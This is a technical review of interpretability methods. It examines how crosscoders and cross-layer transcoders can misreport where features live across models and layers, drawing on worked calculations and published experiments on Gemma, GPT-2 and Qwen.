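If the latent is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the feature's strength times the probability that the feature is present when the latent fires. The chat-only latent in the second solution fires on 120 inputs, and the feature is present in the base model on 100 of them, so $\nu$ is 0.83 and the test detects the shared feature, even though the latent's base decoder norm is zero. But $\nu$ alone can't distinguish a feature that is always present at half strength from one that is present at full strength half the time.

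They then repeat the calculation with two other targets to find the cause. The first is what remains of the base model's activations after subtracting all the other latents, where a feature lost to shrinkage should appear. The second is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations, which should contain a decoupled feature. In the example, the ratio is 0 for the first target and 0.83 for the second, which correctly indicates decoupling.

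On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. Most of them failed the test, which requires a shrinkage ratio below 0.2 and a decoupling ratio below 0.5. The crosscoder also had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, much like the low-probability features in the toy model by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

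The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents that looked exclusive, but most of them passed. Its norms also correlated well with the two ratios (0.87 for shrinkage and 0.73 for decoupling).

Minder and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not rely on the ratios. They added the chat decoder vectors of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. They compared the more exclusive half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents, ranked by decoder norm, with the less exclusive half. Early in a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap to normal output, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the norms did not rank the latents usefully. This shows that the BatchTopK norms identify latents that matter for chat behaviour, though a shared feature that chat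 training only strengthened could matter too.

All of these results come from real models, where the true features are unknown and the latent-scaling test has to serve as the ground truth. Planted features would make it possible to measure how often the test is wrong.

BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents, so this remedy for false locality may cause a crosscoder to miss features that really are exclusive. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. BatchTopK favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2. They tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, but this produced more decoupling as well as more exclusive latents, so they kept the original method.

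### From two models to many layers

Shrinkage, decoupling and the competition for latents all follow from the loss, so they should also affect crosscoders trained on layers, where decoupling could be common. Suppose layer 2 adds a French-text feature on 100 easy inputs, and layer 5 adds the same feature on 20 harder ones. After layer 5, the feature is present on all 120. An L1 crosscoder could learn one latent for the early layers and another for the late layers, which together incur the same penalty as a single latent covering both. A researcher might then report two separate features, one early and one late, when there is only one.

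The remedies are harder to transfer. Designated shared latents have the same decoder vector at every layer, but feature directions drift from layer to layer. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention that the latents could share only the vector's length. That would allow drift, but the equal norms would make a feature that is absent from some layers appear to be spread across all of them.

The latent-scaling test also assumes that the direction stays the same across layers. Letting the fit choose any vector at each layer would remove this assumption. The table compares calculated results from the two versions for two of the planted classes described earlier, assuming the latent fires exactly when its planted feature does and no other features interfere.

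| Planted feature | True strengths | Estimate with a fixed direction | Estimate with a free direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, turning by 30 degrees per layer | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Local to layer 1, with a different feature in layer 3 on 80% of the same inputs | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.8, 0 |

The fixed-direction measure understates the spread of the rotating feature, while the free-direction measure shows spread for the local one. Running both would at least identify the uncertain cases, because their results differ on exactly these features.

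Layers also differ from models because each layer feeds into the next, so a later layer may contain a feature only because an earlier one wrote it. Barez and colleagues say crosscoders show which features persist unchanged and which ones later computation modifies. The two-model tests cannot check this claim, because the two models compute their shared features separately.

The residual stream makes some profiles much more common than others. Most features probably appear at some layer and stay, whereas a feature exclusive to one of two models needs no special explanation. The generator Jiralerspong and Bricken used also adds noise that is independent between models rather than cumulative.

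A crosscoder can also go wrong in many more ways when it has more than two sources. A feature can be present in two models in three patterns (the first, the second or both), but in eight layers it can be present in 255. An L1 crosscoder can split a feature shared by two models in only one way, but it can divide one copied through eight layers into separate latents in 4,139 ways, all with the same penalty. The bias of BatchTopK also grows with the number of sources. With eight layers, a latent that reduces the error by 0.13 in each layer ranks above a local latent that reduces it by 1.0.

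The closest test with more than two sources is in *SharedSAE* (2026), which planted 512 features in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions. A single dictionary with one latent per feature for all the models recovered as many features as separate dictionaries whose latents could be freely matched afterwards. Training on all the models together also improved recovery, most of all for the narrowest model. However, the test did not measure whether the dictionary could detect when a feature was missing from a model.

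## When does a feature local to one layer appear spread?

The tests on two models provide little evidence about false spread, but calculation can predict when it should occur. A measure can report several layers for a local feature because of where the dictionary takes its data, because other features fire at the same time, or because merging latents lowers the sparsity penalty. The data may also contain nothing that distinguishes the feature from another. Numbers for planted features are new calculations unless a source is named. These calculations assume that each feature is either off or on with value 1, and that there is no noise.

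### Where the dictionary takes its data

Suppose the MLP of layer 3 in an eight-layer network writes a feature with strength 1, and no later layer erases it. In a dictionary trained on MLP outputs, an ideal latent for this feature has a decoder norm of 1 at layer 3 and 0 elsewhere, so its norm coherence is 1. In a dictionary trained on the residual stream, the ideal latent has a decoder norm of 1 at each of layers 3 to 8, because the feature is still present after each of them, so its norm coherence is 6. This value overstates the feature's spread only if we read it as the number of layers that compute the feature.

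Persistence may also explain why the latents for closing braces and short word fragments in Demou and colleagues' Gemma2-2B fmxcoder appear spread. Like the digit detector, they depended on a single layer, but their norm coherences were 5.5 and 6.5. A feature present in all eight layers would score 5.5 if it lost 11% of its strength per layer, and 6.5 if it lost 6%.

MLP outputs are a better place to look for computation, but they miss any feature that attention writes, and a later MLP that amplifies a feature adds a second layer to its profile. Lindsey and colleagues combined the two sites by training a crosscoder on activations from before an MLP and from its output. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, for features found only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. They interpret the output-only group as newly computed features. Repeating this at every layer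 would be a sensible way to find where a planted feature originates, but the group found in both could mix features that the MLP amplifies with features that it only passes on in a new direction.

Rescaling each layer before training, as Lindsey and colleagues did, changes the profile again. If $\sigma_\ell$ is the overall size of layer $\ell$'s activations, a feature of strength $s_\ell$ gets the decoder norm

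$$N_\ell = \frac{s_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

The feature from layer 3 still has the same strength in six layers, but its norms now shrink as the stream grows.

| Growth of the stream per layer | Norm coherence in the residual stream |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| 5% | 5.33 |
| 20% | 3.99 |
| Doubling | 1.97 |

When the residual stream doubles in scale at each layer, the norms fall from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and eventually 1/32. Measuring the residual stream then gives nearly the right answer for computation, but only by accident. Rescaling can also create spread. A feature that doubles in strength along with the stream, from 1/32 at layer 3 to 1 at layer 8, has a true norm coherence of 1.97, but rescaling makes its six norms equal and raises the coherence to 6. Multiplying each decoder norm by $\sigma_\ell$ after training recovers the original strengths, provided no penalty distorted the norms during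 training.

A layer's overall size may also be a poor basis for rescaling, because a single direction can dominate it. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of a layer's variance and its values double in the next layer, while everything else stays the same. The total variance rises by a factor of 3.7, so after dividing by its square root, every unchanged feature appears to fall to 0.52 of its earlier strength.

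*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a dominant direction can make a crosscoder's latents unstable across random seeds. In its test with two identical copies of one layer, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents reappeared in a run with another seed. Giving each copy its own output scale did not help (2.0%). Letting the direction with the most variance bypass the crosscoder raised the share to 91.3%, while letting a random direction bypass it gave only 3.3%. When the highest-variance direction was doubled in one copy, the bypass raised the share from 3.7% to 83.0%. A latent's layer profile is of little use if the latent does not reappear in a run with another seed, so a test with several layers should probably remove dominant directions and not only rescale.

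### A correlated feature without its own latent

Suppose feature $f$ is local to layer 1 and feature $g$ is local to layer 2. Each fires on 10% of inputs, and $g$ is present in 60% of $f$'s firings. The dictionary has a latent that fires exactly when $f$ does, but no latent for $g$. The decoder can still reduce the error at layer 2 by using $f$ to predict $g$. The best decoder norm there is the slope of a regression of $g$ on $f$:

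$$w_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.06-0.01}{0.09} = 0.56.$$

A second calculation confirms this. $g$ is present on 60% of the inputs with $f$ and 4.4% of the inputs without it, a difference of 0.56. The decoder's bias accounts for the 4.4%. The latent for $f$ therefore has a norm coherence of 1.56, even though $f$ is in only one layer. If $g$ gets its own latent, that latent explains everything at layer 2, and the best value of $w_2$ is 0.

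The true effect should be larger, because the encoder can also read $g$. Since the two features are equally frequent, the best single linear latent reads their average and writes both at full strength, which gives a norm coherence of 2. The squared error per input falls from 0.062 to 0.040.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) ran this kind of experiment at a single layer. It planted two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained a sparse autoencoder with one latent. In one version, the second feature fired only when the first did, and on 20% of those occasions. The latent gave the second feature about a quarter of the first one's weight in both the encoder and the decoder. The linear calculation gives 0.24 or 0.25, depending on whether the model has a bias, while tying the latent to the first feature alone gives 0.20. When the features were correlated but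 could also fire separately, an autoencoder with two latents recovered both perfectly.

These results carry over to layers. A crosscoder adds up the encoder contributions of all layers, so it is equivalent to one autoencoder trained on all the layers' activations joined into a long vector, as long as the sparsity rule does not treat the layers separately. TopK, BatchTopK and the L2-of-norms penalty all meet this condition. A feature in layer 1 and a feature in layer 2 are then two perpendicular directions in the long vector, as in the toy model.

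With more layers, a local feature can look far more spread. If $g$ is copied through layers 2 to 8, the latent for $f$ has a norm of 0.56 in each of them, and its norm coherence is 4.9. This exact case is probably rare, because $g$ explains seven times as much as $f$, so the latent is more likely to represent $g$. That latent would also cover part of $f$, and $f$ would have no latent of its own. If $f$ were matched to this latent, its score would be about 7.6 layers.

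Many weak correlations can have the same effect as one strong one. Suppose layer 2 contains 100 features without latents, each of which is five percentage points more likely to fire when $f$ does. If their directions are perpendicular, they give $f$'s latent a norm of $\sqrt{100}\times 0.05 = 0.5$ at layer 2, though no single feature explains it. Features that are less likely to fire when $f$ does also add norm, because the norm doesn't depend on the sign of the slope. If $g$ fires on 10% of inputs but never together with $f$, the slope is −0.11 and the norm is 0.11. If $g$ fires on only 1% of inputs, again never with $f$, the norm is 0.01, so negative correlations should matter mainly for features that fire often.

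Chanin and colleagues also looked for this mixing, which they call feature hedging, in language models. They added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued the training and measured how much further the old decoder vectors moved along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The difference was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

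The same procedure could test a crosscoder without any planted features. If the norm of $f$'s latent at layer 2 comes from a missing $g$, it should shrink once $g$ has a latent, whereas a copied feature should keep its norm. The result would need careful interpretation, since new latents can change old ones in other ways.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents still mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, demonstrates this with a five-feature model in which one feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. When the L0 was 1.8 instead of the true 2, the latents for those four features each included part of the first feature's direction but no part of each other's. When the correlation was −0.4, they included the first feature's direction with a negative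 sign, and when there was no correlation, there was no mixing. Mixing increased as the L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the planted features.

Because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK here, their experiment also describes a two-layer crosscoder if we assign the first feature to layer 1 and the other four to layer 2. The latents of four of these five local features then have some norm in a layer where their feature is absent.

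The proof that a low L0 forces mixing includes a small worked example with two features and two latents, only one of which may fire per input. The first feature fires alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%. The correct latents have a mean squared error of 0.4, while replacing the first latent with a 60:40 mixture of the features reduces the error to about 0.154. If the two features belonged to different layers, the mixed latent would have a norm coherence of 1.67. The incentive to mix is even stronger than the example suggests, because one latent for the first feature alone and another for the pair would reconstruct every input perfectly. The latent for the pair would write equally to both layers.

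The proof requires only that the two features sometimes fire together, even if they are uncorrelated. But mixing did not appear in the experiment when the features were uncorrelated, probably because the proof omits bias terms, which can absorb a feature's average in a trained autoencoder. A planted test should therefore give the crosscoder a separate decoder bias for each layer. Without these biases, even independent features could produce false spread.

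In the larger model in *Sparse but Wrong*, which has 50 features, setting the L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. The true L0 was 11. An L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many latents correct, while an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the dictionary. An experimenter who has to guess the L0 should therefore start with a value that is too high rather than too low.

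A shortage of latents and a low L0 can also occur together. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 25 latents on the 50 features, the best L0 was close to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active on average. Some mixing remained even at that L0, because half of the features had no latent.

For real models they propose choosing L0 with the help of the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors, which was lowest at the true L0 in the toy models. They recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents, they estimate an L0 of about 200 to 250. Demou and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 latents and allowed 64 to be active for eight layers of this model at once. A smaller dictionary should have a lower L0, but halving the number of latents in the toy model lowered it by only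 31%. The same reduction here would give very roughly 140 to 170 for a single layer, still well above 64. Mixing may therefore account for part of the high norm coherence in the crosscoders, although persistence in the residual stream is a simpler explanation for most of it.

### What each sparsity penalty rewards

Return to $f$ and $g$, with no latent for $g$ and a latent that fires exactly when $f$ does. Let $b_\ell$ be the latent's best decoder norm at layer $\ell$ without a penalty, and $p$ the share of inputs on which it fires. Under the L1-of-norms penalty with strength $\lambda$, the best norm becomes

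$$w_\ell = \max\Big(0,\; b_\ell - \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)}\Big).$$

With $p = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts $0.56\lambda$ from every layer. The L2-of-norms penalty multiplies all the norms by one common factor instead.

| Strength $\lambda$ | L1-of-norms: norms at layers 1 and 2 | Norm coherence | L2-of-norms: norms at layers 1 and 2 | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.56 | 1.56 | 1.00, 0.56 | 1.56 |
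| 0.5 | 0.72, 0.28 | 1.38 | 0.76, 0.42 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0 | 1.00 | 0.51, 0.29 | 1.56 |

The difference comes from the slope of each penalty at zero. Under L1-of-norms, the penalty grows at a constant rate with the norm at layer 2, starting from zero, and at $\lambda = 1$ this rate cancels the benefit of predicting $g$. The L2-of-norms penalty depends on $\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$, which is flat in $w_2$ at $w_2 = 0$ as long as $w_1$ is positive. A tiny norm at layer 2 therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty but still reduces the error. Some false norm remains until the penalty is strong enough to eliminate the whole latent.

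L1-of-norms shrinks true norms as well as spurious ones. At $\lambda = 1$, it removes $f$ from any layer where $f$ is truly present with a strength of 0.56 or less, which is the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues describe. Rescaling makes this worse. In a stream that doubles at each layer, a penalty of 0.5 leaves the feature from layer 3 with norms of 0.72 at layer 3, 0.22 at layer 4, and zero at the next four layers. Multiplying by $\sigma_\ell$ afterwards leaves those four norms at zero.

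One experimental result does not quite fit the L2-of-norms calculation. When Chanin and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient in their one-latent autoencoder from 0.001 to 0.1, the mixing of positively correlated features disappeared. An autoencoder has a single decoder vector per latent, so its penalty corresponds to L2-of-norms. They attribute the result to the encoder, because a latent that reads both features fires more often, which increases the penalty. That explanation does not apply to the decoder, where the calculation still predicts 0.10 of the second feature, since that feature fired on 20% of the inputs with the first and 10% of those without it. They may have counted such a small amount as no mixing, or training may have removed it for a reason the calculation leaves out. A stronger penalty did not help when the second feature could fire only with the first, or when the two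 features were negatively correlated.

So far the dictionary has had one latent too few, but the penalties also differ when there are enough latents to represent every feature separately. The next table compares the value of each penalty for one merged latent and for separate latents, on an input where all the features in question are active.

| Features that are on | Latents | L1-of-norms | L2-of-norms | Active latents |
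|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature with strength 1 in four layers | One merged | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| | Four separate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $f$ in layer 1 and $g$ in layer 2 | One merged | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| | Two separate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A local feature in layer 3 and a more general one in all eight layers | One merged | 8.41 | 3 | 1 |
| | Two separate | 9 | 3.83 | 2 |

L1-of-norms is neutral in the first two cases, while L2-of-norms and TopK favor the merged latent. Merging is correct for the feature in four layers but produces false spread for $f$ and $g$, and the penalties cannot distinguish the two cases.

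Adding latents may first remove false spread and later bring it back. With a third latent, the dictionary can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(f-g)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(g-f)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(f+g-1)$ for $f$ alone, $g$ alone and the pair. The reconstruction stays perfect, the average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and the L2-of-norms penalty falls by 18%. The latent for the pair has a norm coherence of 2. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier example by Demian Till, in which a dictionary learns a latent for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle". A score that matches each planted feature to its best latent might miss the problem, because $f$ still has a latent with the right profile, and only that latent's low recall would reveal the error. In a language model, a researcher who found the latent for the pair would see a feature spread over two layers.

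The last case in the table concerns features in a hierarchy, such as "golden retriever" and "dog". Sparse autoencoders are known to merge these through feature absorption, in which the latent for the general feature stops firing when the specific one is present, and the latent for the specific feature writes both directions. If "dog" is present in all eight layers and "golden retriever" only in layer 3, the specific latent has a norm of 1.41 at layer 3 and 1 in the seven others. Its norm coherence is 5.9, even though "golden retriever" is present in only one layer.

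Absorption lowers even the L1-of-norms penalty here, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors at layer 3 has length 1.41, while their separate lengths add up to 2. The reduction is only 7%, compared with 22% under L2-of-norms. If the general feature were absent from layer 3, absorption would again leave the L1-of-norms penalty unchanged. A wider dictionary would probably not help, since absorption gets worse with width.

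The available measurements point in the same direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues state that, for crosscoders on two models, summing the norms encourages exclusive latents and a joint norm does not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues found that the L2 version better balances reconstruction error against the number of active latents across all layers, as more merging should. In language models, BatchTopK autoencoders showed more feature hedging than those with an L1 penalty. These results do not show how much of the merging was wrong, since copied features should be merged.

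### Features that never come apart

No penalty or dictionary size can separate two local features, $f$ in layer 1 and $g$ in layer 2, if they always fire together with proportional values. If we scale their directions $u$ and $v$ so that both features have the same value $c$, the activations are $a^1 = c\,u$ and $a^2 = c\,v$. A single feature whose direction changes from $u$ to $v$ between the layers gives the same activations, so any measure that uses only activations is wrong in one of the two cases. If $f$ and $g$ fire on the same inputs but their values vary independently, the activations contain two separate numbers, and a dictionary can in principle find both features.

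Features that rarely fire separately are almost as hard to distinguish in practice. Suppose $f$ and $g$ each fire on 0.1% of tokens and are together on 99% of those. In 500 million training tokens, $f$ appears without $g$ 5,000 times, so the data does contain evidence that they are distinct. But merging them into one latent adds a squared error of only 0.00001 per token. Using a spare latent for an unrelated feature that also fires on 0.1% of tokens would reduce the error by a hundred times as much. Minimizing error therefore favors covering unrelated features as rare as one in 100,000 tokens before separating $f$ and $g$.

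Separating such features requires changing the inputs or the network. An experimenter can build inputs on which only one of the two should fire, or delete $f$ at layer 1 and check whether $g$ still appears at layer 2. If $g$ still appears, it does not depend on $f$ at layer 1, so it is not simply a copy of $f$. If $g$ disappears, it may be a copy of $f$ or a different feature that the network computes from $f$.

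### Predictions still untested on several layers

No published study seems to have tested any of these predictions on a crosscoder with features planted in several layers. The predictions for TopK and BatchTopK are the most likely to hold, because a crosscoder with either rule is an autoencoder on a longer vector, which the single-layer experiments already cover. But those experiments did not include copied features or noise that accumulates along the residual stream.

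L1-of-norms has no equivalent in a single-layer autoencoder, so its predictions need a separate experiment. With $f$, $g$ and one latent, a stronger penalty should lower the norm coherence until it reaches 1. The exact values in the table hold only if the latent does not respond to $g$, but with a trained encoder it probably will. The corresponding prediction for L2-of-norms, that the norm coherence never reaches 1, is less certain because a strong penalty removed the mixing in one autoencoder.

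The effect of rescaling on planted features is also unmeasured, as is absorption between a local feature and one present in every layer. Absorption deserves priority because it produces the largest false spread of any case here in which the local feature has its own latent, and because it is simple to test. An experimenter would plant the same local feature twice, once below a general feature copied through all the layers and once independent of it, and compare the norm coherence of the two latents.

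## Can a computation in several steps be mistaken for one spread feature?

When one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer uses it, a dictionary may replace both steps with a single latent that writes to both layers. The latent then looks like one spread feature, although each layer computes something different. Researchers have found this error in cross-layer transcoders in tests with planted features.

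A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to trace circuits through MLPs. The simplest way to cover a whole network is to train one transcoder per layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead let each latent write to all later layers as well as its own. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents of that layer have the activations

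$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{enc}\,x^\ell\big),$$

where JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a learned threshold and replaces any other with zero. The prediction for the layer's MLP output adds up what the latents of this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{dec}\,a^k.$$

Training minimises the error in these predictions plus the penalty

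$$\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{dec,i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big),$$

in which the norm is the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined together. Because tanh levels off at 1, a latent that writes a lot adds little more to the penalty than one that writes a moderate amount.

This design is attractive mainly because it shortens explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented all of them with latents in layer 1. For an analogy between capitals, it reduced the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. A missing latent is also less likely to break a short path. Other groups have since adopted the method, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for it.

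Ameisen and colleagues also warned that the shorter, cross-layer explanation in this example could be wrong. It leaves out an interaction that appears in the per-layer version, where Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the language model really works that way, the cross-layer explanation is wrong, but the model's true mechanism is unknown.

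### A two-step computation with a known answer

Georg Lange and colleagues avoided this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* by setting a network's weights by hand. The network has two MLP layers and four inputs, each 1 for true or −1 for false. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

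$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Each of these nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they do not interfere.

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and $f$ is ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0. The second pair has the same values, so $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 0. The second layer gives $i$ = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1, which is correct because both XORs are true. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ and $i$ both drop to 0.

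Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and per-layer transcoders for comparison. Both kinds reconstructed the outputs of the two layers perfectly. But under enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no latents in the second layer and eight in the first, which together acted as a lookup table. Four of the eight corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detected that one XOR was false and cancelled the values that did not belong. The per-layer transcoders kept the second step, using second-layer latents that read only $e$ to $h$ and fired only when the expression was true.

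This is false spread of computation. The first layer alone computes $e$ and $g$, and the second alone computes $i$, so all three are local in the MLP outputs. A latent that detects (1, −1, 1, −1) and writes all three values at strength 1 has decoder norms of 1.41 in the first layer and 1 in the second, so its norm coherence is 1.71. A researcher could easily mistake it for a single feature that both layers help to compute.

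The latent also misrepresents what causes $i$. Because the latent depends only on the original inputs, the transcoder predicts that $i$ would stay the same if the second layer never received $e$ and $g$. In the real network, $i$ would be 0.

### Why skipping a step pays

Lange and colleagues attribute this mistake to the training objective. Under TopK or L2-of-norms, an active latent can write to more layers with little or no extra penalty. The same incentive can also merge local features from different layers.

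The Boolean network is small enough to check this by calculation. A first-layer latent can recognise any one of the 16 inputs by adding the four values with the right signs and firing only if the total exceeds 3. Twelve inputs produce a nonzero output, so a complete lookup table needs twelve latents. The following averages over the 16 inputs assume perfect reconstruction and leave out the tanh and the standardisation that Lange and colleagues applied to the activations.

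| Dictionary | Active latents | L2-of-norms | L1-of-norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per neuron | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, separate latent for $i$ | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lookup table that also writes $i$ | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

A per-layer transcoder can learn either of the first two dictionaries, so it may also memorise inputs, even though it can't skip a layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates such memorisation with a layer that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the layer treats it like any other. Olah points out that per-layer transcoders replace a model one step at a time, which limits how far their mechanism can depart from the real one. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit, because one latent can replace nonlinear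 steps in several layers.

The third dictionary, which skips the second layer, has a quarter fewer active latents than the second dictionary and a 15% lower L2-of-norms penalty. Its L1-of-norms penalty is the same. Lange and colleagues consider L1-of-norms, which sums the norms layer by layer, the most promising remedy, though they had not tried it. By this calculation, it would remove the incentive to skip the layer but would not favor the correct solution, so training could still end up with either.

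Hansen, who replied to the work online, had experimented a little with summed norms in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the number of active latents varied between layers. This counts against the remedy, but he also said that the coefficient inside the tanh became harder to set, which implies that he summed the norms inside the tanh. In that case the reward for skipping would remain. With $c=1$, the latent that writes $e$, $g$ and $i$ has a penalty of tanh(2.41) = 0.98, while separate latents for the two layers have a total penalty of tanh(1.41) + tanh(1) = 1.65. Applying tanh to each layer's norm before summing would be a better test of the proposal, because it would make the two penalties equal.

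Olah suggests another possible remedy, which penalises a transcoder if small changes to its input affect its output differently than they affect the MLP's. This penalty removed the memorised latent in his toy model. It should also work against skipping. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), raising $e$ by 0.1 just before the second layer raises $i$ by 0.1, but a cross-layer transcoder without second-layer latents predicts no change. Nobody seems to have tried the penalty on the Boolean network. Olah also doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where superposition makes an MLP respond to small changes in ways unrelated to the active features.

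### How much the small network proves

A lookup table is easy to learn with only 16 inputs, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that one may be infeasible for larger problems. A network that checks ten XORs instead of two needs 20 neurons in the first layer and still only one in the second, but a transcoder that skips the second layer with a lookup table needs 1,024 latents to write the final value. With 20 XORs, it would need over a million. Skipping should therefore become a poor option when a computation has many equally common inputs.

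Inputs in text are much less evenly distributed. A widely copied sentence is a single input that recurs very often, so a dictionary can devote a latent to it. If this reasoning is right, the error should be worst for memorised text and mild for computations that combine their inputs in many ways. A planted test could check this by increasing the number of XORs and, separately, making a few of the inputs much more frequent than the rest.

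The experiment also never tested the transcoder on inputs outside the 16 it was trained on. One reader suggested using values other than 1 and −1, which could distinguish a lookup table from a dictionary with an exact copy of the second-layer neuron. For (1.4, −1.4, 1, 1), the network gives $e$ = 1.8 and $i$ = 0.8. The exact copy would also give $i$ = 0.8, but the lookup table would give $i$ = 0, because the totals of the latents that write $i$ reach at most 2.8, too low for any of them to fire. This calculation uses the hand-built lookup table, and the trained one may differ.

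Lange replied that two different mechanisms can give the same outputs even on unfamiliar inputs, just as two methods of multiplication give the same products. Passing such a test would not prove that a transcoder has the right mechanism, though failing it would show that the mechanism is wrong. With a network this small, the test would take minutes.

### Indirect evidence from language models

If early latents in a cross-layer transcoder do the work of later layers, the later layers should have few active latents. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer, and the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. They also jointly trained per-layer transcoders with otherwise matched settings. These had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the imbalance does not come from the activations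 themselves.

They also compared existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, measuring how much each layer's latents contributed to the model's top prediction. Contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers in the per-layer version, but nearly all came from the first two layers in the cross-layer version.

Both results fit the theory, but a transcoder without any errors would also shift activity toward earlier layers, because it is meant to represent an amplified feature once, in the layer where it first appears. The measurements don't show how much of the shift is intended. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different projects, so other differences in training may contribute.

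In a case study on the same model, Lange and colleagues asked how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence, after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders contained latents in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents for this prediction connected mainly to the first two layers.

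A researcher using the first dictionary would conclude that Gemma uses general grammar here, while one using the second would conclude that it has memorised the text. The steering results support the first account because they show that the verb direction affects the model's output. But they don't show how much that direction contributes to the normal prediction, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer version could be right in this case.

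Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder to study how GPT-2 compares numbers, which earlier work had already mapped. The replication recovered interesting structure but differed from the earlier account in some ways. It is again hard to say which account is wrong, because the earlier one was also inferred from a trained model.

Newer results complicate this. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method activates exactly 360 latents per token and learns how to divide them among the layers. Most went to the middle of the network, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the surplus in the early layers with Lange and colleagues'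 argument that early latents can write to later layers with little extra penalty.

The GPT-2 pattern, in which the first layer dominates, therefore doesn't hold for every model and training method. A JumpReLU version for Qwen also peaked in layer 16. Its penalty depended only on the number of active latents, so writing to more layers did not increase the penalty, which should have created a strong bias towards the first layer. Only a surplus in some early layers and a shortage in the last ones still fit the predicted pattern, and legitimate merging of amplified features could also produce these.

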